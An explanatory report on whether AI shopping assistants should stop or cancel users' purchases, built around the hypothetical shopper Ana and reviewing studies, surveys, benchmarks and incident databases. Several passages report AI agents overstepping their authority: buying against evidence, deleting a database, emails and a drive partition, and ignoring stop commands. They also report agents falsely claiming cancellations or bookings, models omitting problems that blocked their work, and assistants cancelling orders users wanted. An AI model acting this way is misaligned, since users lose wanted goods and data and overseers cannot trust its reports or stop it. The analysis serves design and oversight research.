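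Some of the overreach is hard to excuse as a difference of opinion. Even when an item's card marked it as a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models bought it 89% of the time. In 60% of the purchases they made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or contradictory.

A stated price limit had the clearest effect. Price hardly mattered below the limit. Under the three more permissive instructions, the models bought between 91% and 99% of the time whether the item cost 12% of the limit or 90% of it. When an otherwise ideal item cost 120% of the limit, the models bought it 0.4% of the time, and even those that had bought every time below the limit stopped buying.

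The models respected a limit that the user had stated, which is good news for anyone who wants to rely on a standing instruction. The result is weaker evidence about whether Ana would want the costume order stopped. The researchers added the over-limit case after the main study and the fifteen people did not judge it, so nobody knows how many of them would have paid the extra 20%. Ana's order would also take her only 4.5% over a monthly total, and she placed it herself.

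### How much people disagreed

The fifteen people often disagreed about the same card. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any two of them gave the same answer about half the time, and their judgments were unanimous in only 20% of cases.

People agreed most about final sales, where nearly everyone wanted the assistant to check first, and least about price and taste. When only the price changed, two people gave the same answer 39% of the time, not much more than the 33% expected if they picked among the three answers at random. Ana's assistant has to judge price, so other people's answers would be a poor guide to hers.

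Even on all-favourable cards, people didn't generally allow the assistant to buy without asking. Of the 63 judgements Shimizu and colleagues collected on these cards, 26 were to allow an automatic purchase, 33 to require confirmation first and 4 to refuse the purchase. An assistant that followed the average preference would therefore overreach with some users and be too cautious with others, even if its makers had measured the average accurately.

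Some of the disagreement may come from people being unsure of their answers. Nobody judged the same card twice, so the researchers couldn't check whether people would answer the same way again. But each person's answers on some cards partly predicted their answers on others, which would not happen if they had been answering at random.

### Learning one person's rule

The researchers therefore fitted a separate, simple statistical formula to some of each person's answers and used it to predict the rest. With 30 to 40 answers per person, predictions of whether someone would allow an automatic purchase were 79% accurate for the median person, with a range of 61% to 93%.

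The 79% is less impressive than it looks because many of the fifteen people gave the same answer most of the time. A program that ignored the card and always guessed each person's more common answer would be right about 68% of the time. The formula still did better than the alternatives. Choosing the best combination of model and instruction for each person reached only 72%, mainly because changing the combination can make an assistant buy more or less overall but not match its choices to the particular purchases a person minds.

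For Ana, collecting 30 to 40 answers would take about a month of household orders. But the formula used direct answers about how far the assistant may go. It would probably do worse with purchase records alone, the main basis for an inferred limit.

A rule learned from one kind of purchase may not fit another. One person judged all 270 cases, so the researchers could train a program on that person's answers about clothing and test it on their answers about hotels, and vice versa. The program correctly predicted which of the three answers the person would choose 31% to 32% of the time, compared with 83% to 91% when it was trained and tested on the same kind of purchase. One person's answers are weak evidence about people in general, but they are still a reason for an assistant that has learned Ana's grocery habits not to assume it knows her wishes about a costume.

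Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's pattern into a short card of written rules, such as confirming first if an item is non-returnable, and gave the card to the models. With the card, every model made fewer purchases in cases where the person had not allowed an automatic purchase. The models bought in 39% to 87% of these cases without the card and 11% to 48% with it.

But the rules also more than doubled the share of permitted purchases that the models failed to make, from 0.15 to 0.36. This was partly because the models asked the person more often, which does less harm than holding back without asking. They chose to confirm in 32% of cases instead of 4%, while the people had wanted confirmation in 50%.

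The researchers fitted each card to the same cases they tested it on, so the models did not have to predict anything. The test shows how well a model follows a good description of somebody's wishes. An assistant that has to work out the description itself would make further mistakes.

A less personal approach also worked well. A second model checked each planned purchase and asked the shopper only if the product information did not settle the shopper's main concern. This removed all the purchases made on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, the model asked 181 questions, compared with 657 when always asking. The check used product information from the researchers' own cards, so it still needs testing on real shops.

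The whole study has similar limits. The fifteen participants came from the researchers' network. One was on the research team and another joined it later, though leaving those two out did not change the main results. The participants played shoppers they had read about and spent no money. The researchers measured purchases that people didn't want and delegated purchases that the models failed to make. Such a failure resembles the assistant not ordering the costume Ana asked for, but not the assistant cancelling an order she placed.

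### When most stops are mistakes

Even if an assistant is good at predicting regret, most of its cancellations can still be mistakes. Suppose Ana makes 1,000 purchases and would regret 50 of them. Her assistant cancels 90% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950.

right stops = 0.90 × 50 = 45

wrong stops = 0.10 × 950 = 95

| | Assistant stops it | Assistant lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
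| **Purchases Ana would regret** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Purchases she would not regret** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The assistant stops 140 purchases, 95 of them (68%) wrongly. This is because Ana is happy with 19 purchases for every one she regrets, so a small error rate among the many good purchases produces more stops than a high success rate among the few bad ones.

A company could truthfully advertise this assistant as 90% accurate, since it handles 900 of the 1,000 purchases correctly, but an assistant that never stopped anything would be 95% accurate. For the same reason, the 79% in the study means little unless it is compared with the 68% from guessing the most common answer.

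For at least half of its stops to be right, the assistant could wrongly stop no more than 45 of the 950 good purchases, or 4.7%. It could instead step in only where regret is common. If Ana regretted 200 of the 1,000 purchases, the same assistant would stop 180 of those and 80 good ones, so 31% of its stops would be wrong. This is a reason to limit stops to cases such as suspected scams, or to people who have asked for help with compulsive buying.

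A simple count of mistakes treats a wrong stop and a regretted purchase as equally bad. With 95 wrong stops and 45 right ones, stopping purchases does more good than harm only if a regretted purchase is at least 2.1 times as bad as a wrong stop. That could be true if the regretted purchases are expensive and the wrongly stopped ones are bags of coffee. If the user needs a costume by Friday, wrongly stopping the order is probably worse than letting through a purchase they regret.

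If the assistant cancels orders without telling Ana, she can't object to the 95 wrong cancellations, and the company may count all 140 as money saved. If the assistant asked her about those 140 orders instead, she would get about six questions a month.

### What people did with rules they wrote themselves

Asking users also leads to errors, which designers might not expect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (August 2026) tested whether people are better protected when they write rules in advance. The 113 participants, US residents who did not work in the software industry, each supervised an imaginary assistant through one day of trip preparation.

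The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 went beyond the tasks. Two were attempted purchases, of $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass. The assistant also tried to call the airport, delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages and post publicly about the trip.

Yan compared three designs. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed the actions it judged to fit the task and asked the participant about the rest, including all seven extra actions. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, setting "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

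| | Approve every action | AI reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| **Average number of questions** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Extra actions blocked** | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| **Extra actions approved when asked** | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| **Average time spent, including writing rules** | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest extra actions. They differed significantly from the group that approved everything, but not from the AI-reviewed group once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups let nearly all the required actions go ahead.

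The rules protected people so little because participants set most of them, 114 of 140, to "ask", which left the decision until the assistant attempted the action. The assistant attempted 245 extra actions in this group. The "ask" rules sent 199 of these back to the participants, who approved 133. The "allow" rules let through 15 more, and the "never" rules blocked the other 31. Participants had therefore personally approved about 90% of the extra actions that went ahead.

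That explains how the extra actions got through, but not why this group approved them more often than the others did. Part of the reason is that the "never" rules had already blocked some actions that strict participants would have refused, which raises the approval rate for the rest. But even counting the automatic blocks, 60% of the extra actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% and 46% in the others. Tiredness doesn't explain the difference either, since the group that was asked the most questions approved the smallest share. Perhaps people who had just told the assistant to ask before spending took the question as a sign that their rule was working, and thought less about whether they needed a lounge pass. This is a guess, because Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

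The popularity of "ask" is easier to understand, because a single rule about spending had to cover both the airport ride, which the participant needed, and the lounge pass, which nobody had requested. "Allow" would let both through, and "never" would block both. Before writing the rules, participants had answered two sample questions for each kind of action. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 pairs, and in 53 of those cases participants then wrote an "ask" rule. Another 51 "ask" rules came from people who had answered "ask" to both samples and may like to decide case by case.

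Narrower rules would probably have helped, but they would not have settled every case. All the attempts to read private information were actions the task didn't need, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without getting in the way. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that rule, since they could not know what would come up that day. Ana's $400 budget has the same weakness, although the number makes it look more decisive than an "ask" rule.

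Yan's data contain one measurement of unwanted stops. Ten of the 16 "never" rules were about private information, which no required action needed. The other six were broad and blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required, which is a lot for so few rules. The assistant told participants about each action it skipped, so these blocks resemble the case where Ana set the limit and the assistant tells her.

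On a seven-point scale, participants rated their sense of control high in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. This makes sense, since the people with the weakest protection had clicked "allow" on nearly everything that got through. The groups were small enough to hide a modest difference, but the ratings clearly did not reflect the 20-point gap in what people blocked. A company that surveys its customers about control would therefore learn little about whether its assistant follows their wishes.

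The extra actions were not necessarily unwanted. Yan classified them by the assigned tasks, and a traveller may be glad of a lounge pass that nobody mentioned. Participants had said what they wanted before the day began, and the designs matched those answers about equally well. Outcomes matched 75% of the time when people approved every action and 74% when the AI reviewed first. The rate for people with their own rules was not reliably different from that 74%.

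Participants also didn't always stick to their earlier answers. In the group with rules, the assistant asked 56 times about an extra action of a kind the participant had earlier said it should never take. Participants approved 24 of these requests, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. An assistant that treated the earlier "never" as the real wish would be favoring what participants said in advance over what they chose while shopping, and the study can't show that the earlier answer was right.

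The study was also short and artificial. The typical session took about 11 minutes, and participants did not risk their own money. Yan added participants to the group with rules after the first round of recruitment, though the result was similar among the 94 people who were assigned at random from the start.

### Answering without reading

People who face the same kind of question many times tend to stop reading it, which researchers call approval fatigue. The largest measurements come from programmers who work with AI agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the work plans the agent showed them.

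Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a practice environment, where one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that replaces most of these requests, so it had a reason to make human approval look unreliable. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects.

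Smaller studies support the same conclusion. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of how agents ask for permission, found that only 3 of 16 users said they read the requests carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. Some reports had both problems.

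Fatigue also makes a user's answers a poor basis for guessing their wishes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Yan suggests that an assistant could find a pattern in the user's answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. Without that confirmation, an assistant might take Ana's hurried agreement to cancel three orders in December to mean that she wants it to cancel such orders in future.

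Nearly all this research is about people who approve too much. A reflexive yes leads to an unwanted purchase when the assistant asks "Buy this?" and an unwanted cancellation when it asks "Cancel this order?" Ana would then be on record as having agreed to the cancellation. No published experiment seems to have tested cancellation prompts.

The 1,000 purchases show how much the wording of the question could matter. Suppose the assistant asks Ana about the 140 orders it would otherwise have stopped. The table compares the results if she gives the answer she would later stand by four times out of five, if she always keeps the order, and if she always cancels it.

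| | Good purchases stopped | Regretted purchases let through | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The assistant stops all 140 without asking** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **It asks, and four in five answers are right** | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| **It asks, and Ana always keeps the order** | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| **It asks, and Ana always cancels** | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Asking never does worse than stopping in this example, and it does much better if Ana reads most of the questions. If she keeps every order, either by reflex or because she wants each item when the question arrives, the questions prevent no regret, but she loses no purchase she wanted. If she cancels every order by reflex, the outcome is the same as stopping. An assistant that expects tired answers should therefore make keeping the order the easy choice. Asking also interrupts her 140 times, which the ask-or-act calculation counts against asking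 but this table leaves out.

Approval fatigue may also be a smaller problem for shopping than for programming. The testers' attention dropped after 50 requests in one session, whereas Ana would get six questions a month. People also seem to consider a question more carefully when it describes a whole decision, as Claude Code's users did with plans. "This order will bring your monthly total to $418" is more like a plan than a line of code. An assistant that asked about all 40 of her monthly orders would lose much of that advantage.

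### What people say they would delegate

Companies often use surveys to decide how much an assistant should do alone. The largest one that Shimizu and colleagues cite covered 25,590 people in 16 countries in January 2026. *Talk to my AI agent* (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), the original report from the consultancy Accenture, divides delegation into stages. In the survey, 74% of people would have an agent carry out specific tasks, such as reordering a product or organising a return. About a third (32%) would let the agent choose within a budget but approve the choice themselves before paying. Only 9% would let it complete purchases alone within limits they had set.

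In Accenture's sample request for the last stage, the customer tells the agent to take over the grocery shopping and "stick to $200 a week". This is very close to Ana's budget, so most people in the survey did not want the arrangement that defenders of standing instructions have in mind. But the customer only limits how much the agent may buy and doesn't tell it to cancel what the customer buys.

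Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found similar reluctance in April 2026 among adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. Their main worries included losing control and not knowing who would be liable for errors. Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026) found that the share of Americans willing to let AI make purchase decisions was highest for goods such as household supplies, at 11%, while 31% would let it narrow the choice.

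Other surveys give very different results. A survey by the marketing agency Croud found that 69% of Americans would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, 42% said they were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. The range from 9% to 69% probably reflects differences in the questions more than differences in the people surveyed. Someone who would let an assistant reorder only washing powder can truthfully answer yes to Croud's question and no to Accenture's.

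In two surveys, people were more willing to let AI buy for them when they set a specific condition or could return the goods. *Shopping with AI* (Wilson, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 7,954 people in 15 markets who had heard of AI tools. Of these, 33% already had AI purchase items automatically or would consider it, and 54% already had it watch a price and buy when it drops or would consider that. The second option is a specific instruction, much like asking Amazon's assistant for headphones at 30% off. Retail Dive describes a survey in which 42% of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the purchase within seven days, compared with about a third without that right.

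These answers fit the view that permission should be specific, and they give designers a reason to be careful with purchases that can't be undone. They are less reliable as predictions of what people will do. In China, 66% of Ipsos respondents had used automatic purchasing or would consider it, but only 21% had used it. In India the figures were 60% and 24%. The gap may close as the products improve, or people may have said they would consider it because saying so in a survey didn't commit them to anything.

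People can also judge a particular case differently from what they say in general. In Accenture's survey, 7% of people were willing to leave travel purchases to an agent, the lowest share for any kind of purchase and slightly below fashion, beauty and electronics. Shimizu's fifteen judges allowed automatic purchases in 50% of their answers about hotels and 25% of those about clothes. The judges were a small and unusual group, but they also saw a price, a cancellation policy and a description of the room, which the people in the survey had to imagine.

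Surveys about buying can't show what people want from an assistant that stops purchases. Someone who won't let software spend their money might still welcome software that prevents them from spending it, as customers who turn on gambling blocks do. Someone else might refuse both because they want to make every decision themselves. These two people would answer Forrester's question the same way but disagree about whether an assistant should stop their purchases, which is the question that matters for Ana.

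The closest survey is about subscriptions. According to Screenvoice's *Study USA* (2026), the technology company Bango asked 2,500 Americans in January 2026 whether they would let AI subscribe to, manage and cancel services for them automatically. Overall, 20% would, as would 40% of Generation Z. Because the question combined subscribing with cancelling, the results don't show whether people object to one more than the other. The question also didn't specify whether the AI would tell them afterwards. People seem to care about explanations, at least for purchases. In a US survey that Wilson cites, 57% of those who would let AI buy for them still wanted to see its reasoning every time.

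## Whether notice and undo work in practice

Asking Ana before every cancellation takes up her attention, and people who get many such questions tend to stop reading them. A company could instead have the assistant cancel first, tell her straight away and offer a button to restore the order. This can replace asking only if the message is true, she sees it in time to act, and the order can still be restored. If any of these fails, she may be no better off than if the assistant had said nothing.

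### Whether agents report what they did

The best test of whether agents accurately report what they did is *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026), a set of simulated booking and cancellation tasks. The user and the website are scripted programs, so each task has a known correct outcome and software can compare the agent's final message with what happened. Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

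In one task, a user named Sofia wants two nights in a Nashville hotel. The agent gets her request, notes on her past preferences, her personal details and her standing instructions. It must choose the cheapest room that meets her requirements, spend no more than $706 and report the name, price and any extras. It can open a room's page, ask her a question, fill in the form and confirm the order. Liu ran each of 192 such situations in a plain version and nine variants, each changing one thing, such as adding a countdown timer or a review written with hidden aims.

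In 12% of the test situations, nothing suitable fits the budget. Under the standing instructions, the agent must book nothing and say so, and it fails the task if it stays silent. These are the benchmark's closest cases to Ana's budget, though the agent declines to buy rather than cancelling anything. Liu counts them in an overall score, the share of tasks in which the agent made the right choice, stayed within its authority, protected the user's data and reported truthfully. The models scored between 2% and 82%. A simple rule-based program given the same information scored 100%, so the tasks were possible.

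Most booking reports were accurate. Of 25,670 test runs, 2,270 ended with a missing, incomplete or false report. In 795 of those, the agent claimed a booking it had never confirmed, which leaves the user, like Ana, expecting something that isn't coming. One model, OLMo-3.1-32B, made 678 of the 795 false claims. Nine of the 17 models had reporting failures in about 1% of runs or fewer.

The agents' reports of cancellations were less reliable. Liu had the agents try to cancel subscriptions on a site designed to keep customers from leaving. The site showed what the user would lose, offered a discount or a one-month pause, and presented an exit survey before the final confirmation. Of 2,686 attempts on this site, 440 ended without a cancellation, and in 184 of those (42%) the agent told the user it had cancelled.

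The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, produced 108 of the 184 false reports. Without it, the share of failures that agents reported as successes falls to about 26%, which is still too high for a user who relies on the message alone. Nine models cancelled successfully every time.

The kind of failure also seems to affect whether the notice is truthful. Gemma-4-E2B and Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B failed 153 times between them, mostly by accepting the discount or the pause, but falsely claimed a cancellation only 11 times. gpt-oss-20B failed just 7 times and Gemma-4-26B-A4B 13 times, but they reported every failure as a success. These two models had reported truthfully in about 99% or more of their booking runs, so a user who had learned to trust them on ordinary orders would have had no warning that their reports were unreliable after a failure, when notice matters most.

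These users had asked for the cancellations, so the test did not measure unwanted ones. A subscriber who is wrongly told that a subscription was cancelled can at least find the continuing charge on a bank statement, but Ana would have no such charge to find if her assistant wrongly reported that her order was in place.

More capable commercial models can also leave out bad news. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*), so a model's reports can get worse while its general behaviour stays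 much the same.

A missing file is very different from a missing costume, but a model that finishes most of its work and doesn't mention the part it couldn't do could also send Ana a cheerful, accurate summary of her groceries that leaves out the cancelled order.

A company can reduce the risk by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, send the notice. The program could compare the shop's order list with the orders Ana has confirmed and message her whenever one disappears. Liu's software caught the false reports similarly, by checking them against the site's records. The program would miss an order that the assistant never placed, unless it also kept a list of what Ana had asked for.

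### Whether users can see and stop an agent

A true message also has to reach Ana while she can still affect the outcome. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of evidence on this, covering 695 incidents in which people had trouble with AI agents. Few of the incidents concern shopping, and the best-known of those is Operator's unwanted purchase of a dozen eggs, not a cancellation.

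The researchers began with 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for records that the databases had tagged as involving agents, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 records against the original news reports and excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure or no problem in the agent's interaction with people. They then sorted the rest into 12 kinds of failure, revising the definitions more than 16 times. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the incidents, and their classifications agreed well.

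They also recorded how much the agent did alone. A person took part in each step of low-autonomy cases, while in high-autonomy cases the agent led and the person mostly delegated, approved or watched. Six of the 12 kinds of failure are relevant to notice and undo.

| Kind of failure | What went wrong for the user | Incidents (of 695) | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited visibility** | Could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next | 38 | 19 |
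| **Insufficient control** | Could not easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 36 |
| **Boundary violation** | The agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| **No timely intervention** | Saw the problem but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| **Failed stop or handoff** | Tried to stop it or transfer control, without success | 42 | 17 |
| **No effective repair** | Could not undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |

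The databases contain failures that somebody noticed and made public, and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. The data therefore don't show that agents exceed their authority 38% of the time, or that users can nearly always see what an agent does. Severe cases, consumer products and English-language news are probably over-represented. One incident can also count under several headings, so the rows can't be added together.

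The search also missed some incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records they had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that sample was typical, the search missed about 230 incidents. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests that the list of failure categories is fairly complete even though the counts are too low.

The count for limited visibility is the one most likely to mislead in Ana's case, because users can't report a failure they never see.

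The incidents do show how particular safeguards fail. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Even an accurate, instant notice would not have helped. Cancelling an order is similarly quick, so the time Ana has to act depends on how long the shop can still restore the order.

In another case, the user saw the problem as it happened but couldn't stop it in time. In 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting emails from her Gmail inbox in bulk. She repeatedly sent it messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she got to her computer and shut down the program. By then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written summary, adds that the agent had ignored a safety rule she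 had set.

Most people would have had less chance of stopping the agent than Yue, who understood the technology unusually well and was watching the inbox at the time. She sent her stop commands through the same channel as her instructions, and the control that worked was outside that channel. Wang and colleagues found this pattern elsewhere. When an Amazon Alexa device began playing loud music at 2 a.m. in an empty German flat, the owner couldn't stop it from his phone, and the police had to go in and unplug it.

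If Ana replies "Stop, I need that costume" to her assistant's notice, a model may have to interpret her message. The buttons on a notice should therefore send commands directly to the shop or to the program that controls the assistant's permissions.

### Whether a cancelled order can come back

When the assistant cancels Ana's order, she loses its price, the costume set aside for her and her place in Friday's deliveries. Undo works well in a text editor because the computer keeps the earlier version, but a shop doesn't usually hold these things after a cancellation. A "Reorder now" button places a new order on whatever terms the shop offers when she presses it.

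Suppose, as before, that the assistant cancels the order at 10 a.m. on Wednesday and that the shop takes orders for Friday delivery until 6 p.m. Suppose also that the costume is on sale and nearly sold out. What Ana can get back depends on when she reads the notice.

| When Ana learns of the cancellation | What has changed | What she can still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Wednesday, 10:05 a.m.** | The shop has put the costume back on sale | Reorder it for $30, with delivery on Friday |
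| **Wednesday, 1:30 p.m.** | The sale ended at 1 p.m. | Reorder it for $38, with delivery on Friday |
| **Wednesday, 4:30 p.m.** | Someone bought the last one in her child's size at 4 p.m. | Choose another size or costume for Friday |
| **Wednesday, 7 p.m.** | The deadline passed at 6 p.m. | Look for a costume in a local shop |
| **Thursday, 6 p.m.** | Local shops close in an hour | Buy what is left, or borrow one |
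| **Friday, 8 a.m.** | Her child needs the costume | Nothing useful |

The undo button could look the same in the first three rows, but using it costs her $8 by 1:30, and by 4:30 it can't bring back the costume she chose. A notice showing the 10 a.m. price and stock would also become wrong during the day, so the system should check both again before telling her what the button will do.

Card refunds often take several days, and the costume may sell out before Ana gets her money back. If she reorders at once, $60 may be missing from her account until the refund arrives. An assistant that cancelled the order to protect her rent money would then have made the shortage worse.

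A retailer can solve some of this in its own store by keeping the costume reserved until 6 p.m. and honouring the original price, because it controls the stock and the price. An assistant that works across many shops usually has to accept whatever each shop offers. It could pay the extra $8 when its mistake caused the loss, but it can't replace sold-out stock.

In some actual incidents, agents have removed things they could not restore. Wang and colleagues describe an agent, probably the one in the Melbourne gym case, that removed another member from a waiting list while testing what the booking system allowed. When asked to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the member's place. Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues point out that a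 designer can't make an action reversible afterwards if it has already destroyed what is needed to reverse it.

Because undo depends on three conditions, its overall success rate can be much lower than the rate for any one of them. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the notice is true, a 70% chance that Ana then reads it in time, and an 80% chance that the shop can then still restore the order. The chance that undo works is

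0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.532

so undo would rescue only a little over half of the wrongly cancelled costumes. To rescue nine in ten, each step would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

This changes the earlier comparison between asking and acting, which assumed that a notice either reached Ana in time or didn't exist. Keep the invented figures from that comparison, with a 40% chance that she wants the costume and a $60 loss if she ends up without one. Even if a successful undo costs her nothing, the expected loss from cancelling first is

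0.40 × 0.468 × $60 = $11.23

where 0.468 is the chance that undo fails. Asking first costs her $1 of attention. She may also miss the question, in which case the order ships, and there is a 60% chance that she would have wanted the assistant to stop it. With a 30% chance of missing the question and a $5 loss from going over budget without knowing, that adds 0.30 × 0.60 × $5 = $0.90. Asking first therefore costs about $1.90 on average, much less than cancelling first.

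For the $14 bag of coffee, however, skipping the order and telling Ana afterwards is better than asking first. There is only a 20% chance that she wants the coffee, and being without it costs her $6, so the expected loss is 0.20 × 0.468 × $6, or about $0.56, compared with $1 for asking. Notice and undo would have to work only about one time in six to be the better choice. For cheap, routine goods that are easy to buy again, they can replace asking, provided Ana has authorised the assistant to skip those goods. They are a poor substitute when an order has a deadline, limited stock or a price that won't last.

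### Holds, logs, overrides and off switches

A company can improve Ana's chances by adding controls. Four common proposals are a hold before the assistant cancels, a log of its activity, an override that reverses a decision in one step and keeps it reversed, and a switch that turns the assistant off. Their effects differ most when she reads her messages late.

| Design | If Ana sees it at noon on Wednesday | If she sees it on Thursday |
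|---|---|---|
| **Hold that ships at 6 p.m. unless she cancels** | She can release the order or cancel it | The costume is on its way |
| **Hold that cancels at 6 p.m. unless she approves** | She can release the order or cancel it | There is no costume |
| **Cancellation with a one-step override** | She can get the order back | She can prevent the next cancellation but has missed Friday |
| **Activity log without a message** | She can reorder, if she happens to look | She learns why the order disappeared |
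| **Off switch** | It prevents further cancellations, and she must reorder herself | The same, but too late for Friday |

The first two rows describe the same hold but differ in how it ends, which matters more than the hold itself. In an announcement about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that in Codex the model can ask a question and keep doing other work, but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. Waiting is usually safe for a programmer because the code will still be there tomorrow. But if a shopping assistant keeps Ana's order on hold past 6 p.m., it has in effect cancelled the order. A hold on a purchase therefore needs a deadline and an outcome set in advance.

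The timer should also run outside the model, for example in shop software that blocks a cancellation until the timer runs out. A hold that depends on the model to ask first would often not happen. Liu tested models when the agent's notes said that the user was undecided and wanted to be asked before any booking. The models asked in only 46% of runs, and even the one with the best overall score asked in 42%.

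Some direct evidence favours building limits into software. Liu compared a written checklist with a software filter on two models. The filter removed optional form fields, advertising labels and reviews before the model saw them. Without either, Gemma-4-26B-A4B shared unnecessary personal details in about 9% of runs. The checklist reduced this to 7% and the filter to 0.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from about 10% to 7% with the checklist and 3% with the filter. The test was about privacy, but a company could similarly withhold the cancel command from the assistant until Ana allows it.

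A log is more useful for correcting later orders than the current one. If Ana checks it at the end of the month, she may find that the assistant has been counting school things as household spending. But the log would have to include orders the assistant held back. The entries should come from the software that carries out the assistant's actions, because a model that gives the user a false account could write the same account in the log. A log also doesn't prevent the actions it records. At one financial firm in the incident study, someone tricked an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left.

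A user's override must still apply at the next budget check. Suppose Ana presses "Never cancel my orders" and the company saves her choice as a note that the model reads each morning. The model may follow the note for months, then treat an unusually large order as an exception and cancel it. If the company instead records her choice as a permission setting, any later attempt by the model to cancel an order will fail.

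Ana can't tell by talking to the assistant which kind of override she has. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, inspected the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects for AI companions and personal assistants. Some enforced a user's refusal in code, while others relied on instructions that the model was supposed to follow. They read the code without running it, so the study shows how the limits work but not how often they fail.

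Agents sometimes follow written rules. In Liu's cancellation tasks, when the user had ruled out discounts and pauses in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 obstructed attempts. Without that instruction, agents accepted 168. But in 22% of the plain booking runs, the same models submitted a personal detail that the user had told them to ask about first. A clear instruction is worth giving, but Ana shouldn't have to rely on it alone.

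A correction can also stop working. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Microsoft's Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The false statements disappeared for three days and then came back. If Ana had stopped checking, an override that lasted only until the next software update would be worse than having no override.

In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher propose that every shopping agent should have a real "off button", so that people can turn off automation for purchases with personal, cultural or political meaning, such as a gift or a boycott. A child's costume would also fit, so Ana could handle it herself and keep the assistant for groceries. This is more useful than having to choose between full automation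 and none.

The OpenClaw case shows that Ana should be able to use such a switch from her phone, and that it should cut off the assistant's access to her shop and payment accounts without relying on the model to carry out a command. The switch should also leave her existing orders alone. If the costume is on hold when she turns the assistant off, and only the assistant can release it, the switch would cancel the order she was trying to protect. To prevent this, the shop should release held orders by default.

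The evidence for these designs is uneven. Liu tested written rules and a filter, but with a simulated user who always answers correctly and never gets tired. Banks already use delays in their gambling blocks, but they delay a customer's request to remove a limit, not an order. The evidence on Meta's audit trail and on when OpenAI's model waits comes from the companies' own descriptions, and the off button is a proposal. None of these sources measures how many wanted orders would still arrive on time with each design.

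Wang and colleagues suggest a kind of experiment that could test whether notice and undo work. Researchers would keep the model and the task the same, change only the controls, and record whether the user could see, stop and undo a mistake, and who bore the loss. For shopping assistants, they could give several groups the same orders and the same mistaken cancellations, with a hold for one group, an override for another and only a log for a third. The experiment should last for days and let participants read their messages when they normally would, because someone who is already watching the screen will nearly always catch a mistaken cancellation in time.

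## How the law treats a cancellation the user did not request

If neither a notice nor an override gets the costume to Ana by Friday, she may have a legal claim against the shop, her bank or the company behind the assistant. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for people who find charges they didn't want. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on an assistant that silently cancelled a wanted order, and nobody has documented such a case. Ana's claim would depend on how a court applied the older rules.

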